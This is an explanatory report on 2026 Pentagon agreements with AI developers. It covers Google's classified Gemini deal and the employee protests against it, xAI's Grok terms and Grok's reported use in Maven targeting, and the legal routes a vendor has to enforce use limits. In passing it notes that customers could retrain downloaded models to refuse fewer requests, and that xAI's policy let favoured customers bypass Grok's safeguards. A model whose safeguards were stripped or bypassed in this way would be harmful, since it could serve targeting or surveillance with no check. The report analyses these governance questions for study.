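Google used to be much more reluctant to work with the military. In 2018 it was a contractor on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage. Google let the contract lapse after about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work. Palantir then took over, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

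After the protest, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Leaders of its AI laboratory, DeepMind, also signed a pledge that year not to support lethal autonomous weapons. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement but later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026).

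Google's old principles would not clearly have ruled out putting a general-purpose model on a classified network, but they would have made it much harder for the company to help turn that model into part of a weapon. The principles were company policy, so Google could drop them without anyone else's approval.

Google still turned down some military work in 2026. On 11 February it told the government that it was leaving a $100 million prize contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Tom's Hardware reported that Google officially cited a lack of resources, but that internal records seen by Bloomberg showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

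Google could leave the drone contest because it was a separate project. Under a general permission, the department doesn't have to submit each new use of Gemini to Google for review. Google's reviewers can still reject a contract to build a drone swarm, but they may never hear about an officer who uses Gemini to plan a drone attack.

### Google's defense of the deal

Google told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. It said it helps the government with logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure. It called API access to its commercial models, "with industry-standard practices and terms", a responsible approach. It also said it remained committed to a "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without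 appropriate human oversight.

Most of the listed work is uncontroversial, and much of the department's use of Gemini may be similar. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said its AI tools were saving thousands of hours of work every week, eWeek reported. But the reported permission is not limited to the listed areas, and a consensus does not bind the department as a contract term would.

The point about commercial models is somewhat stronger. Google has not said it is building a special model for weapons, and a DeepMind researcher who criticized the deal told Nolan that today's large language models are too slow and big to run inside a drone. Models running in a data center can still help choose targets, as Claude reportedly did during the Iran war.

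Google could also argue that it had little choice. The department had punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted them, so refusing might have hurt Google badly without depriving the military of AI. This is a good explanation for accepting the broad permission, but it does not explain why Google seems to have received less than OpenAI. In March, OpenAI had persuaded the department to accept a sentence against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Bullock said Google's deal lacked even that guarantee. The unpublished text may contain a similar sentence, but Google would have had an obvious reason to mention it once the criticism began.

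### The employee letters

Google's employees organized several protests before the signing:

- In late February, about 250 employees in DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. It asked Dean to stop any deal that crossed "basic red lines", according to Turner, who wrote it.
- In March, more than 900 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI signed a public pledge of solidarity with Anthropic, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s AI defense deal opens federal dollars, ignites ethical debate*.
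- On 27 April, employees sent a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, urging him to refuse classified work. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) counted more than 560 signatures. Other outlets soon reported more than 600, and by 4 May the total was around 1,000, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan.

Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on the day of the letter to Pichai, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The last signatures on the letter therefore came too late to influence the decision, though they might still have influenced what Google did next.

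The employees argued that rejecting "any classified workloads" was the only way to guarantee that Google would not contribute to serious harm. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them." Their position is stricter than that of Anthropic, which wanted to keep supplying classified networks as long as its contract included two bans. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov, which supports the employees' point that a written ban is difficult to enforce on a closed network. Their approach would also require Google to give up harmless classified work, such as translation or repairing software.

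### Turner's proposal

Turner tried to find terms that would let Google take the work. He had first protested against Google's cloud sales to immigration agencies, then broadened his campaign when the department began pressing AI companies over military use. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight system and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an answer.

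Turner later published the proposal as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It combined red lines with a seven-member internal review body, including two members from Google's cloud business. Members would not take part in decisions on their own deals, and the body could delay a deal for at most ten days. Turner also included a power to appeal to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, partly so that Google's negotiators could trade it away.

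A review body could have made sure that someone examined the difference between "should" and "shall" before Google signed a contract. It would have been less useful after the signing, because it would have depended on the department for information about classified uses. The department might have rejected Turner's red lines, as it had rejected Anthropic's. But it had accepted some additional wording from OpenAI, so Google had reason to make a counteroffer.

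When the terms came out, Turner posted that Google "can't veto usage" and had settled for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The first claim matches the reported text, and the second is a fair reading of "should not", though the permission is still limited to lawful purposes. Turner left DeepMind on 9 June. He concluded that society cannot rely on ethically motivated employees to hold firm, and called for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

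### Resignations since the deal

A Google director also resigned over the military contracts, Collins (2026) reported on 12 June in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday time, and resigned in October, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, had resigned earlier that month.

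In August, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentioned the resignations among Google's troubles, along with delayed models and researchers leaving for competitors. This is weak evidence that the military deal was connected to the change.

None of this appears to have altered the agreement. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that workers have less influence than they did in 2018. Layoffs have weakened their position, and after Maven, Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organize.

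Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified work. Google replied that it checks its government contracts for consistency with its AI principles and usage rules, and that staff have ways to raise concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). These checks can affect what Google signs, but they do not bind the department, and Google can rewrite the principles again.

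## xAI and the other suppliers

xAI accepted the department's terms before OpenAI or Google did, but the public knows less about its agreement than about either of theirs. Only the broad permission has come out. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with five more companies, some of which mainly supply computing power or chips. "Any lawful use" means something different for them.

### xAI's February agreement

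On 23 February an unnamed defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The New York Times had reported the signing first. Axios also wrote that xAI had agreed to "all lawful use", citing its own earlier article. In that article, a senior administration official said one company had accepted the standard "at any classification level", and another source identified the company as xAI. xAI did not respond to Axios for either article, and it gave The Intercept no comment in September.

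None of these reports mentions a limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the agreement may contain limits that xAI has never discussed. The public knows OpenAI's limits because OpenAI chose to publish them. The department's silence is also weak evidence that xAI's agreement has no limits, since its May announcement left out OpenAI's limits too.

Still, xAI probably asked for less than OpenAI did. Axios reported that xAI was the only leading AI developer bidding in the department's contest for autonomous drone software, apart from a limited OpenAI bid to turn voice commands into digital instructions. A company that wants to write software for autonomous drones has little reason to demand a ban on autonomous weapons. The bid is not evidence of xAI's position on surveillance.

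The agreement became public the day before Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. xAI was then the only one of Anthropic's three main rivals with a signed deal for classified systems. Defense officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could take its place. But the department could now cite a major developer that had accepted the clause Anthropic was refusing.

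The released contract papers, which cover xAI's 2025 prototype agreement, add almost nothing. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the papers on xAI's classified work.

### What xAI's usage policy covers

xAI's January 2025 policy required customers to obey the law and listed "espionage, spying, stalking, hacking" among its examples of illegal activities (xAI, 2025). Because the policy treated spying as an example of illegal activity, it probably did not prohibit surveillance that an intelligence agency may legally carry out. An agency that bought a year of location records and used Grok to profile the phones' owners could argue that it had broken neither the law nor the policy. xAI's rules therefore seem to have restricted surveillance little more than an "any lawful use" clause does.

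On paper, the policy was stricter on violence. It banned the development of biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction, but did not mention conventional or autonomous weapons, or military customers. It also required customers not to "critically harm" human life or destroy property. Read literally, that would bar an officer from using Grok to plan an airstrike. xAI's business, now called SpaceXSI after its merger with SpaceX, keeps those bans in its current policy.

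xAI's usage policy probably does not bind the military. The 2025 agreement is an "other transaction" (OT), so the policy applies only if the parties wrote it in, and Hegseth told officials in his January memo to avoid such constraints. The 2025 policy also let customers bypass Grok's safeguards if they had xAI's "official blessing".

Ordinary business customers get much less freedom. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow the company to monitor how they use Grok, and to block requests or answers without notice if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken the usage policy. A customer that builds Grok into its own product must also hold its users to rules at least as protective as SpaceXSI's. If Palantir had accepted those terms for its targeting software, it would have had to forbid military analysts from using Grok to harm people. Given what the department does with Grok, these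 terms are very unlikely to apply.

### Grok in Maven and on GenAI.mil

The best evidence of that use is a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's AI chief, in a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centers. The Justice Department filed Stanley's statement on 15 June, when it asked the court to dismiss the case. Stanley wrote that the military had deployed Grok in Palantir's Maven Smart System for work "including targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment", C4ISRNET (2026) reported.

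Stanley also tied Grok to the war in Iran. C4ISRNET reported that American forces used Grok to help strike 2,000 targets in the first four days. But SpaceWar's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes a sentence that attributes those strikes to Maven, which first ran on Claude. According to other reports, Claude helped in the same campaign. Stanley praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model" but did not explain how operators had used it. He also had a reason to emphasize Grok's importance, because the government was arguing that the lawsuit threatened national security. His statement is good evidence that Grok was part of a military targeting system by June. It is much weaker evidence that Grok helped choose the war's first targets, and it does not show that Grok directed an autonomous weapon.

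Stanley's figures also suggest that any supplier would struggle to police this work. Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on the top-secret network each day, which he put at up to six million pages. If one person could review 500 pages a day, reading everything would take up to 12,000 people with the right clearances. Even if the department gave it full access, a supplier would have to rely on automated filters or small samples.

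The department did not add Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff, until 31 August, when it also added ChatGPT, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The portal had previously offered only Gemini. Both new models are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* quotes a description of Grok's benefits as "immediate productivity gains".

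The launch shows that the department was willing to give Grok to a very large workforce for everyday tasks. It is not evidence about classified use, because an Impact Level 5 approval does not let anyone put secret information into the model. The military was already using Grok before the launch. Axios had found it on unclassified systems in February, and by Stanley's account it was in use inside Maven at least two months before it reached the portal.

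### The agreements of 1 May 2026

On the morning of 1 May the department announced agreements with seven companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later, which is why news reports differ on the number of companies. In the announcement, the department approved the companies' technology for Impact Levels 6 and 7.

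The Department of War wrote that it had "entered into agreements" with all eight companies. But according to a spokesperson in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026), some were already on contract while others were still finalizing the details. So the final terms of some agreements may not have existed on the day of the announcement. The department did not disclose when the models would be available or what it was paying.

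It disclosed only one term, the permission for "lawful operational use". Oracle (2026) described its agreement as "for lawful use", without the word "operational". The difference probably means nothing, because press releases usually summarize contracts rather than copy their wording. The department also praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for its missions. It did not mention usage policies, but a vendor that wanted to prohibit some uses would almost certainly have understood that the department disapproved of such limits.

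Emil Michael told CNBC that day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", an obvious reference to Anthropic. He divided the new suppliers into companies with proprietary models, open-source providers and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

The department had fewer models to choose from than the list of eight suggests. In June the government described Grok as one of only three models that could support "mission-critical operations" on both Secret and Top Secret networks, Gizmodo reported. Stanley also claimed that the department's ability to carry out its mission would suffer if the lawsuit kept xAI from improving Grok. That claim is hard to reconcile with the May announcement, in which the department said it was avoiding dependence on any one AI vendor. If Stanley was right, xAI had some bargaining power over its terms, though there is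 no public evidence that it used it.

### Cloud hosts, chip makers and downloadable models

For a company that runs its own model, an "any lawful use" clause mainly removes its usage policy. The company may still have filters, and it can usually see at least some of what customers do. The other suppliers have different kinds of control, and some have almost none after they deliver the product.

**Cloud hosts.** Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle provide the data centers and software that models run on. A host can let the department use its own services for anything lawful, but it can't give away the rights of a developer whose model it hosts. The department may be able to reach the same model through two contracts. If an analyst used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's classified cloud, OpenAI's written limits would bind the department only if Microsoft's agreement repeated them, as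 with an integrator. OpenAI might have a complaint against Microsoft, depending on their terms with each other, but might have none against the department.

A host also has only crude technical control. It can shut down a server or close an account, which is enough to worry an official applying NSPM-11. But a host that doesn't read its customers' data can see how much computing power they use without knowing what they use it for. To that host, profiling a million Americans may look much like translating a million documents.

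Nvidia is best known for the processors that run AI models. Someone who owns a processor generally doesn't need the maker's permission to use it for a lawful purpose, so an "any lawful use" clause adds very little to a sale of chips. A chip also can't detect whether it is being used to forecast weather or to select targets. The Intercept cited an August report in the New York Times on fully autonomous drones whose software runs on Nvidia chips. A usage clause in Nvidia's agreement with the department would have given the company no practical way to stop them.

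The clause could matter more for Nvidia's software and its downloadable models, which come with licenses. The department has not said which of these products the agreement covers.

**Suppliers of downloadable models.** Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, develops open models. Customers receive the weights of such a model and can run it on their own machines. The department could copy the model onto a closed network or a drone and retrain it to refuse fewer requests. The supplier would not see the requests and could not switch the model off. OpenAI promised to keep its models in the cloud, but a supplier of open models can't make an equivalent promise because the customer keeps the weights.

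The license is then the supplier's only remaining control. Some open licenses already allow any use, so an "any lawful use" clause would change nothing. Others include a usage policy, and the clause would remove that limit. Developers often also publish a model card, a document describing what a model is for. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that model cards can list out-of-scope uses but are not legally binding. A model card's warning against using the model to choose targets would be about as weak as the statement in Google's reported agreement that its system "is not intended for" certain uses.

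Downloadable models suit NSPM-11 very well because the supplier cannot block or disable them. A supplier that objects to autonomous weapons has to turn down the deal or get a limit into the license before delivery. Afterwards it can refuse to provide the next version, but the department keeps the old one.

### What Congress has asked for

Senator Elizabeth Warren had been asking about xAI since September 2025, when she questioned its $200 million contract after Grok produced antisemitic posts. Her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025) also lists concerns about misinformation, xAI's access to government data and whether Elon Musk was benefiting improperly from his time in government. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't address antisemitic output or misinformation, since using an unreliable model can be legal.

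In her letter of 6 July 2026, Warren asked Hegseth whether the terms were identical for all eight companies and, if not, why they differed. She also asked how xAI's February terms compared with the terms announced in May, so it is unclear whether xAI signed one agreement or two. She asked why the department had picked Reflection, which had not publicly released a model, and whether any official had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. Another question was whether talks with any company besides Anthropic had failed.

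An earlier request in March produced almost no details of the contracts. There appears to be no public answer to the July letter, though the department may have replied privately.

The available evidence suggests that the terms are not identical:

| Company | What is public about its terms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with some written limits | Contract excerpts that OpenAI published |
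| Google | Any lawful government purpose, with a "should not" sentence and a duty to adjust filters | Mostly one anonymous source |
| SpaceX (xAI) | All lawful use; no reported limit | Unnamed officials and a source cited by Axios |
| Oracle | "Lawful use" | Oracle's press release |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | Department of War announcement |

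The eight companies may all have accepted much the same permission, with extra terms for those that asked. Warren's question matters because the department can choose which model to use for a job, so the least restrictive agreement would determine what it could do. For example, if OpenAI's contract forbids a surveillance program and xAI's does not, officials can run the program on Grok.

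## What a vendor can do if it thinks a limit has been broken

Suppose a company's contract allows the Defense Department to use its model for any lawful purpose, with the firm limit that an officer must review each target the model selects before an attack. One of the company's engineers, who has a security clearance and works at a combatant command, sees the model rank 200 possible strike targets overnight. In the morning an officer approves the list in blocks of 20, spending about a minute on each block. The engineer doesn't think this counts as reviewing each target. The department's lawyers answer that an officer approves every strike, that the strikes are lawful, and that the contract requires nothing more.

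The case is invented, but the military has comparable tools. Commanders can use Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate lists of targets that meet certain criteria, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

The company can have a valid complaint even if every strike is lawful, because its contract has a separate rule about review. With only an "any lawful use" term, it would have to show that the strikes were illegal. What it can do about the complaint depends on how the department bought the model:

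| | FAR contract | OT | Through an integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers first | The department's contracting officer | Whoever the agreement names | The integrator |
| Who can overrule that answer | An appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims | Possibly a court | A court, in a case against the integrator |
| Likely time | Often more than a year | No standard timetable | Often more than a year, unless a court grants an emergency order |
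| Does the use continue? | Almost certainly | Probably, unless the agreement pauses it | Probably, unless the integrator cuts access |
| Likely remedy | Money, or a ruling on what the contract means | Whatever the agreement provides, or money | Money from the integrator |

### Who can hear the complaint

The engineer can report the list only to a manager and a lawyer whom the department has cleared for this program. If the company has no such lawyer, it must ask the department, its opponent in the dispute, to approve one.

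The engineer could also go to the department's inspector general, whose staff can hear classified complaints. But the inspector general mainly looks for illegality, waste and abuse, and a disagreement over the meaning of "review" in a contract fits none of these very well.

The company was lucky to learn of the list. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that more than 20,000 military staff were using Maven by May 2025. No vendor could post an engineer beside each of them. Without the engineer, the company would probably be in the same position as Anthropic, which could not see the military's prompts to Claude.

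### Under a FAR contract

Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, the company starts by sending a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the department. The company can ask for money or for the "adjustment or interpretation of contract terms", in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's definition of a claim, quoted in the reference chapter *Contract Disputes Act*. It could therefore ask for a decision that the contract requires an officer to look at each target separately.

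The contracting officer works for the department and will probably consult its lawyers, who have already approved the target list. For a large money claim, the officer has 60 days to decide or set a date for deciding. If the officer misses the deadline, the company can treat the silence as a refusal. It then has 90 days to appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, or a year to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Either route often takes more than a year, and the losing side can appeal again. On 1 February 2026, defense contracting officers switched to a revised FAR chapter on disputes under the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 33*, but Congress set these deadlines by statute, so an agency can't change them by rewriting the FAR.

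The company normally has to keep supplying the model during a dispute, because the standard disputes clause requires contractors to "proceed diligently with performance of the contract." Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) defended this rule on the ground that the military still needs the contractor's support for its mission.

The basic clause does leave the company an argument for stopping work. It covers claims "arising under" the contract, meaning those that another clause can resolve, such as a disagreement over the price of a change. A claim that the government broke its promise arguably only relates to the contract, so the company might say that a serious breach frees it to stop. Doing so would be very risky. The department can use a longer version of the clause that also covers breach claims. And if a judge later decided that the officer's quick approvals did count as review, the company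 would be the one in breach. GSA's standard terms for commercial software have long been stricter still, requiring a supplier that believes an agency is in breach to keep performing while it pursues its claim.

The remedy is usually money because of sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue the government only where Congress has allowed it. For contracts, Congress has mostly allowed suits for payment. The board could rule that the contract requires separate review of each target, which would make the practice harder for the department to defend in later disputes. But neither the board nor the Court of Federal Claims can order commanders to stop using the list. The company can't easily get that order from an ordinary federal court either, because those courts generally refuse to hear claims that rest on a government contract. Anthropic's win in California rested on the Constitution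 and statutes instead.

The company's damages are also hard to calculate. Contract damages are meant to put a party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise, but the company did not lose a sale when an officer approved targets too quickly. It might recover the extra amount it would have charged for a license without the review rule, or it might recover nothing.

A lawsuit can take years and recover little. In 2016 a German company, Bitmanagement, sued because the US Navy had installed its 3D graphics software on hundreds of thousands of computers without paying for that many copies. The Court of Federal Claims ruled for the Navy, an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2021, and the company won $154,400 in 2022. The case was about copyright, but there too the law allowed the company to recover only money.

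### Under an other transaction

The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) says there is "no statutory process" for settling disagreements about the terms or performance of OTs, because the Contract Disputes Act does not cover them. It says officials "may wish" to write a procedure into the agreement, and recommends consulting lawyers about deadlines for raising and answering complaints and about settling them at the lowest level possible before anyone sues. None of this is mandatory. The guide applies to more and more of the department's software, because a March 2025 order from Hegseth made OTs a default choice in the department's main program for acquiring software, according to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*.

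Two OTs could therefore treat the engineer's complaint very differently. One might require the officers to stop using the list for ten days while senior people from both sides look at it. Another might make an under secretary's decision final and require the company to keep the model running whatever happens. If the agreement has no procedure for complaints, the company can write to whoever signed it, and the officers can keep approving targets in the meantime.

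This freedom could help a vendor because no default rule obliges it to keep performing. A company with enough bargaining power could negotiate a right to pause one disputed use, which FAR contracts rarely offer. There is no public evidence that any of the AI companies has this right. OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the government broke the terms. But Tillipman noted in Washington Technology that the company had not disclosed how much notice it must give, whether the department gets a chance to fix the problem first, or how the two sides would settle a dispute.

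If talks fail, it is uncertain whether any court will hear the case. Castellano (2019) argued in *Other Transactions Are Government Contracts* that an OT is a contract despite its name. If that is right, the company can sue under the Tucker Act, which allows contract claims against the government in the Court of Federal Claims. But McDowell, in *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, called disputes over the performance of OTs a "jurisdictional black hole" and proposed requiring a clause that entitles the injured side to money. Without such a clause, the company in the example might spend the first year of its lawsuit arguing over whether the court has jurisdiction. Even if it won that argument, it would most likely still be suing for money.

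### Through an integrator

A company's model can also run inside an integrator's targeting software without the company having signed anything with the department. Claude reached Maven this way. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, even though public money paid for its development, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

The developer is less likely to find out, because the engineers working alongside the officers are now employed by the integrator. They may not know about the review rule in the developer's agreement, and they have little reason to report a good customer.

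The integrator may never have put the review rule into its own contract with the government. In that case the department has broken no promise, and even if the developer finds out, its only complaint is against the integrator.

If the integrator's contract contains the rule, the integrator still generally holds the right to make a claim. The developer is treated much like a subcontractor, which normally has to ask the main contractor to bring a claim for it. The integrator would have to accuse one of its largest customers of breach for the sake of a supplier it might be able to replace. In one exception, the Navy had bought Bitmanagement's software through a reseller, but the company had dealt with the Navy closely enough for the courts to find an implied license between the two.

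The developer's better option is to sue the integrator. This arrangement is the only one of the three in which a judge might stop the use fairly quickly, because an ordinary court can order a private company to honor a contract. But the judge would have to consider the public interest, and the government would almost certainly intervene to argue that the order would endanger a military operation.

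The commercial terms may not help the developer much either. OpenAI's general service terms on file with Carahsoft, which resells software to the government, let a customer build OpenAI's models into its own product and offer that product to others. If an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, the customer may end the agreement. A developer that tightened a filter to block target lists might therefore lose the customer without changing what the military does. These terms probably don't govern classified work, but they show what a developer ordinarily offers.

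Government contracts also tend to pass obligations down from contractors to their suppliers. The Department of Defense tells its officials to consider which terms a contractor should pass down, such as rules on audits and security. A developer's limit has to go up through the integrator to the department. *Harden It or Ship It?*, by the law firm Ward & Berry, predicts that NSPM-11, which also covers subcontractors, will bring tougher pass-down terms. Integrators may well start asking developers to promise never to withdraw a model.

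### Secrets in court

A company that gets its case before a judge still has to prove what happened. The best evidence in the example would be the system's records of the 200 targets and how long the officer spent on them, which are classified. Courts and the appeals board can hear some classified cases if the lawyers have clearances. But the government can claim the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a case if disclosing it would harm national security.

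The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). The Navy canceled the A-12 stealth aircraft in 1991 and blamed its two contractors for the delays. The contractors replied that the government had withheld technical knowledge they needed. The government said that litigating that claim would reveal secrets about stealth. The Court held that when secrecy makes it impossible to decide a plausible defense, judges should leave both sides where they stood on the day the lawsuit began. The parties settled in 2014.

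That rule hurts whichever side needs the court to change something. In the A-12 case, it stopped the government from using the courts to recover more than a billion dollars it had paid the contractors. In the target dispute, the company would probably need the ruling. If a judge left both sides where they stood, the officers would keep the model and the company would keep its fee.

### Ending or changing the contract

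The department can act without waiting for a ruling. Under most FAR contracts, it can terminate for convenience at any time. It can also order some changes on its own, though changes to contracts for commercial products usually need the vendor's agreement.

Under an OT, both powers depend on the agreement's text. The Department of Defense advises officials to consider including a right to change the agreement without the company's consent, and says they may need one to make sure that "critical requirements are met". A commander could easily describe fast targeting as a critical requirement. A vendor that accepts such a clause should exclude its use limits from the clause's scope. Otherwise, the department might delete the review rule and offer some compensation.

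The guide also says the agreement should specify when the company may leave. Its examples are mostly commercial, such as a company finding that the technology is not worth further investment, and they do not include a prohibited use. The guide suggests that if the company leaves, the government might recover its investment or receive rights to software created during the project. If that software included a custom military model, the department could keep using it after the company left.

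Even a clear right to terminate the contract is a crude way to enforce a limit. Tillipman pointed out that termination means withdrawing the technology entirely, and that by then the disputed use has already happened. To object to how one command reviews targets, the company in the example would also have to withdraw its model from translators and mechanics.

### Whether the government would let a vendor leave

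The military might also refuse to stop using the software. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Amodei told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The evidence for this plan is thin, because the Post attributed it to one unnamed person, according to the passage reproduced on the link blog skybrian-links. But the plan is consistent with the February threat, reported in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), to invoke the Defense Production Act and use the software even without Anthropic's agreement. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped that threat in favor of the supply-chain designation.

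The Defense Production Act gives the president two kinds of power that matter here (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The government can move its orders to the front of a company's queue, which it does regularly. It can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate the company's services on conditions the president considers necessary. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear.

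To keep the target list going, the government would need to order the company to supply the same model without the review rule. It would argue that it was ordering an existing product on different terms. The company would answer that it sells no such product, and the regulations generally let a firm reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thought the act's broad wording slightly favored the government. An order to retrain the model to stop refusing requests would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the order might violate the company's freedom of speech.

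Because disobeying such an order is a crime, Rozenshtein expected a company to comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order, which it can sometimes get within days. A vendor might get a hearing sooner if the government forced it to supply a model than if the government broke a promise about how it would use one.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to extend them by five years. If Congress let them lapse, the government would need another authority to compel supply.

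The government may not need to compel the vendor to do anything if it already has a working copy of the model. When a model runs on a closed network that the vendor can't reach, the vendor can withdraw it only by asking the department or its cloud host to switch it off. If they refuse, copyright law generally limits the vendor to a claim for money against the government, even when a contractor runs the copy with the government's permission. In effect, the government can keep the model while it disputes the payment. A vendor that runs the model itself, as OpenAI says it does, is in a stronger position, which is one reason the government is trying to take that control away through NSPM-11.

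### Bargaining power without a clause

A vendor could argue that such disputes are really settled through negotiation rather than law, because a company whose model the military depends on can call a senior official and resolve the matter in an afternoon. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down* quotes a defense official who said in February that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

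This argument is good even if the vendor can't shut the model off. A copy on a closed network keeps working, but it falls behind within months as newer models come out, and the military also wants the vendor's engineers to fix problems. Unless the contract promises the next model, the vendor can decline to sell it. In the example, asking the officer to look at each target separately would take the department perhaps an hour or two a day. Many officials would accept that to stay on good terms with a good supplier.

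Anthropic's experience supports part of the argument, because the department could not replace Claude quickly. The 180 days it had allowed for removing Anthropic's products ended on 2 September. More than a week later, it still expected to need until October to move its last classified work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In late October, Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement, although the reports they cite on its difficulties date from March.

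But that dependence did not get Anthropic the two bans it wanted. It may have made things worse, because a customer that relies heavily on a supplier has more reason to fear its objections, and the D.C. Circuit accepted doubts about whether Claude would perform as grounds for excluding the company. Eight companies are now cleared for classified networks, so officers may also be able to give a disputed job to another company's model.

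A vendor's bargaining power is therefore greatest when it has the best model and asks for something small. The company in the example has a fair chance of getting the officer to slow down. If it asked the military to stop using its model to rank targets, the department would probably look for a new supplier.
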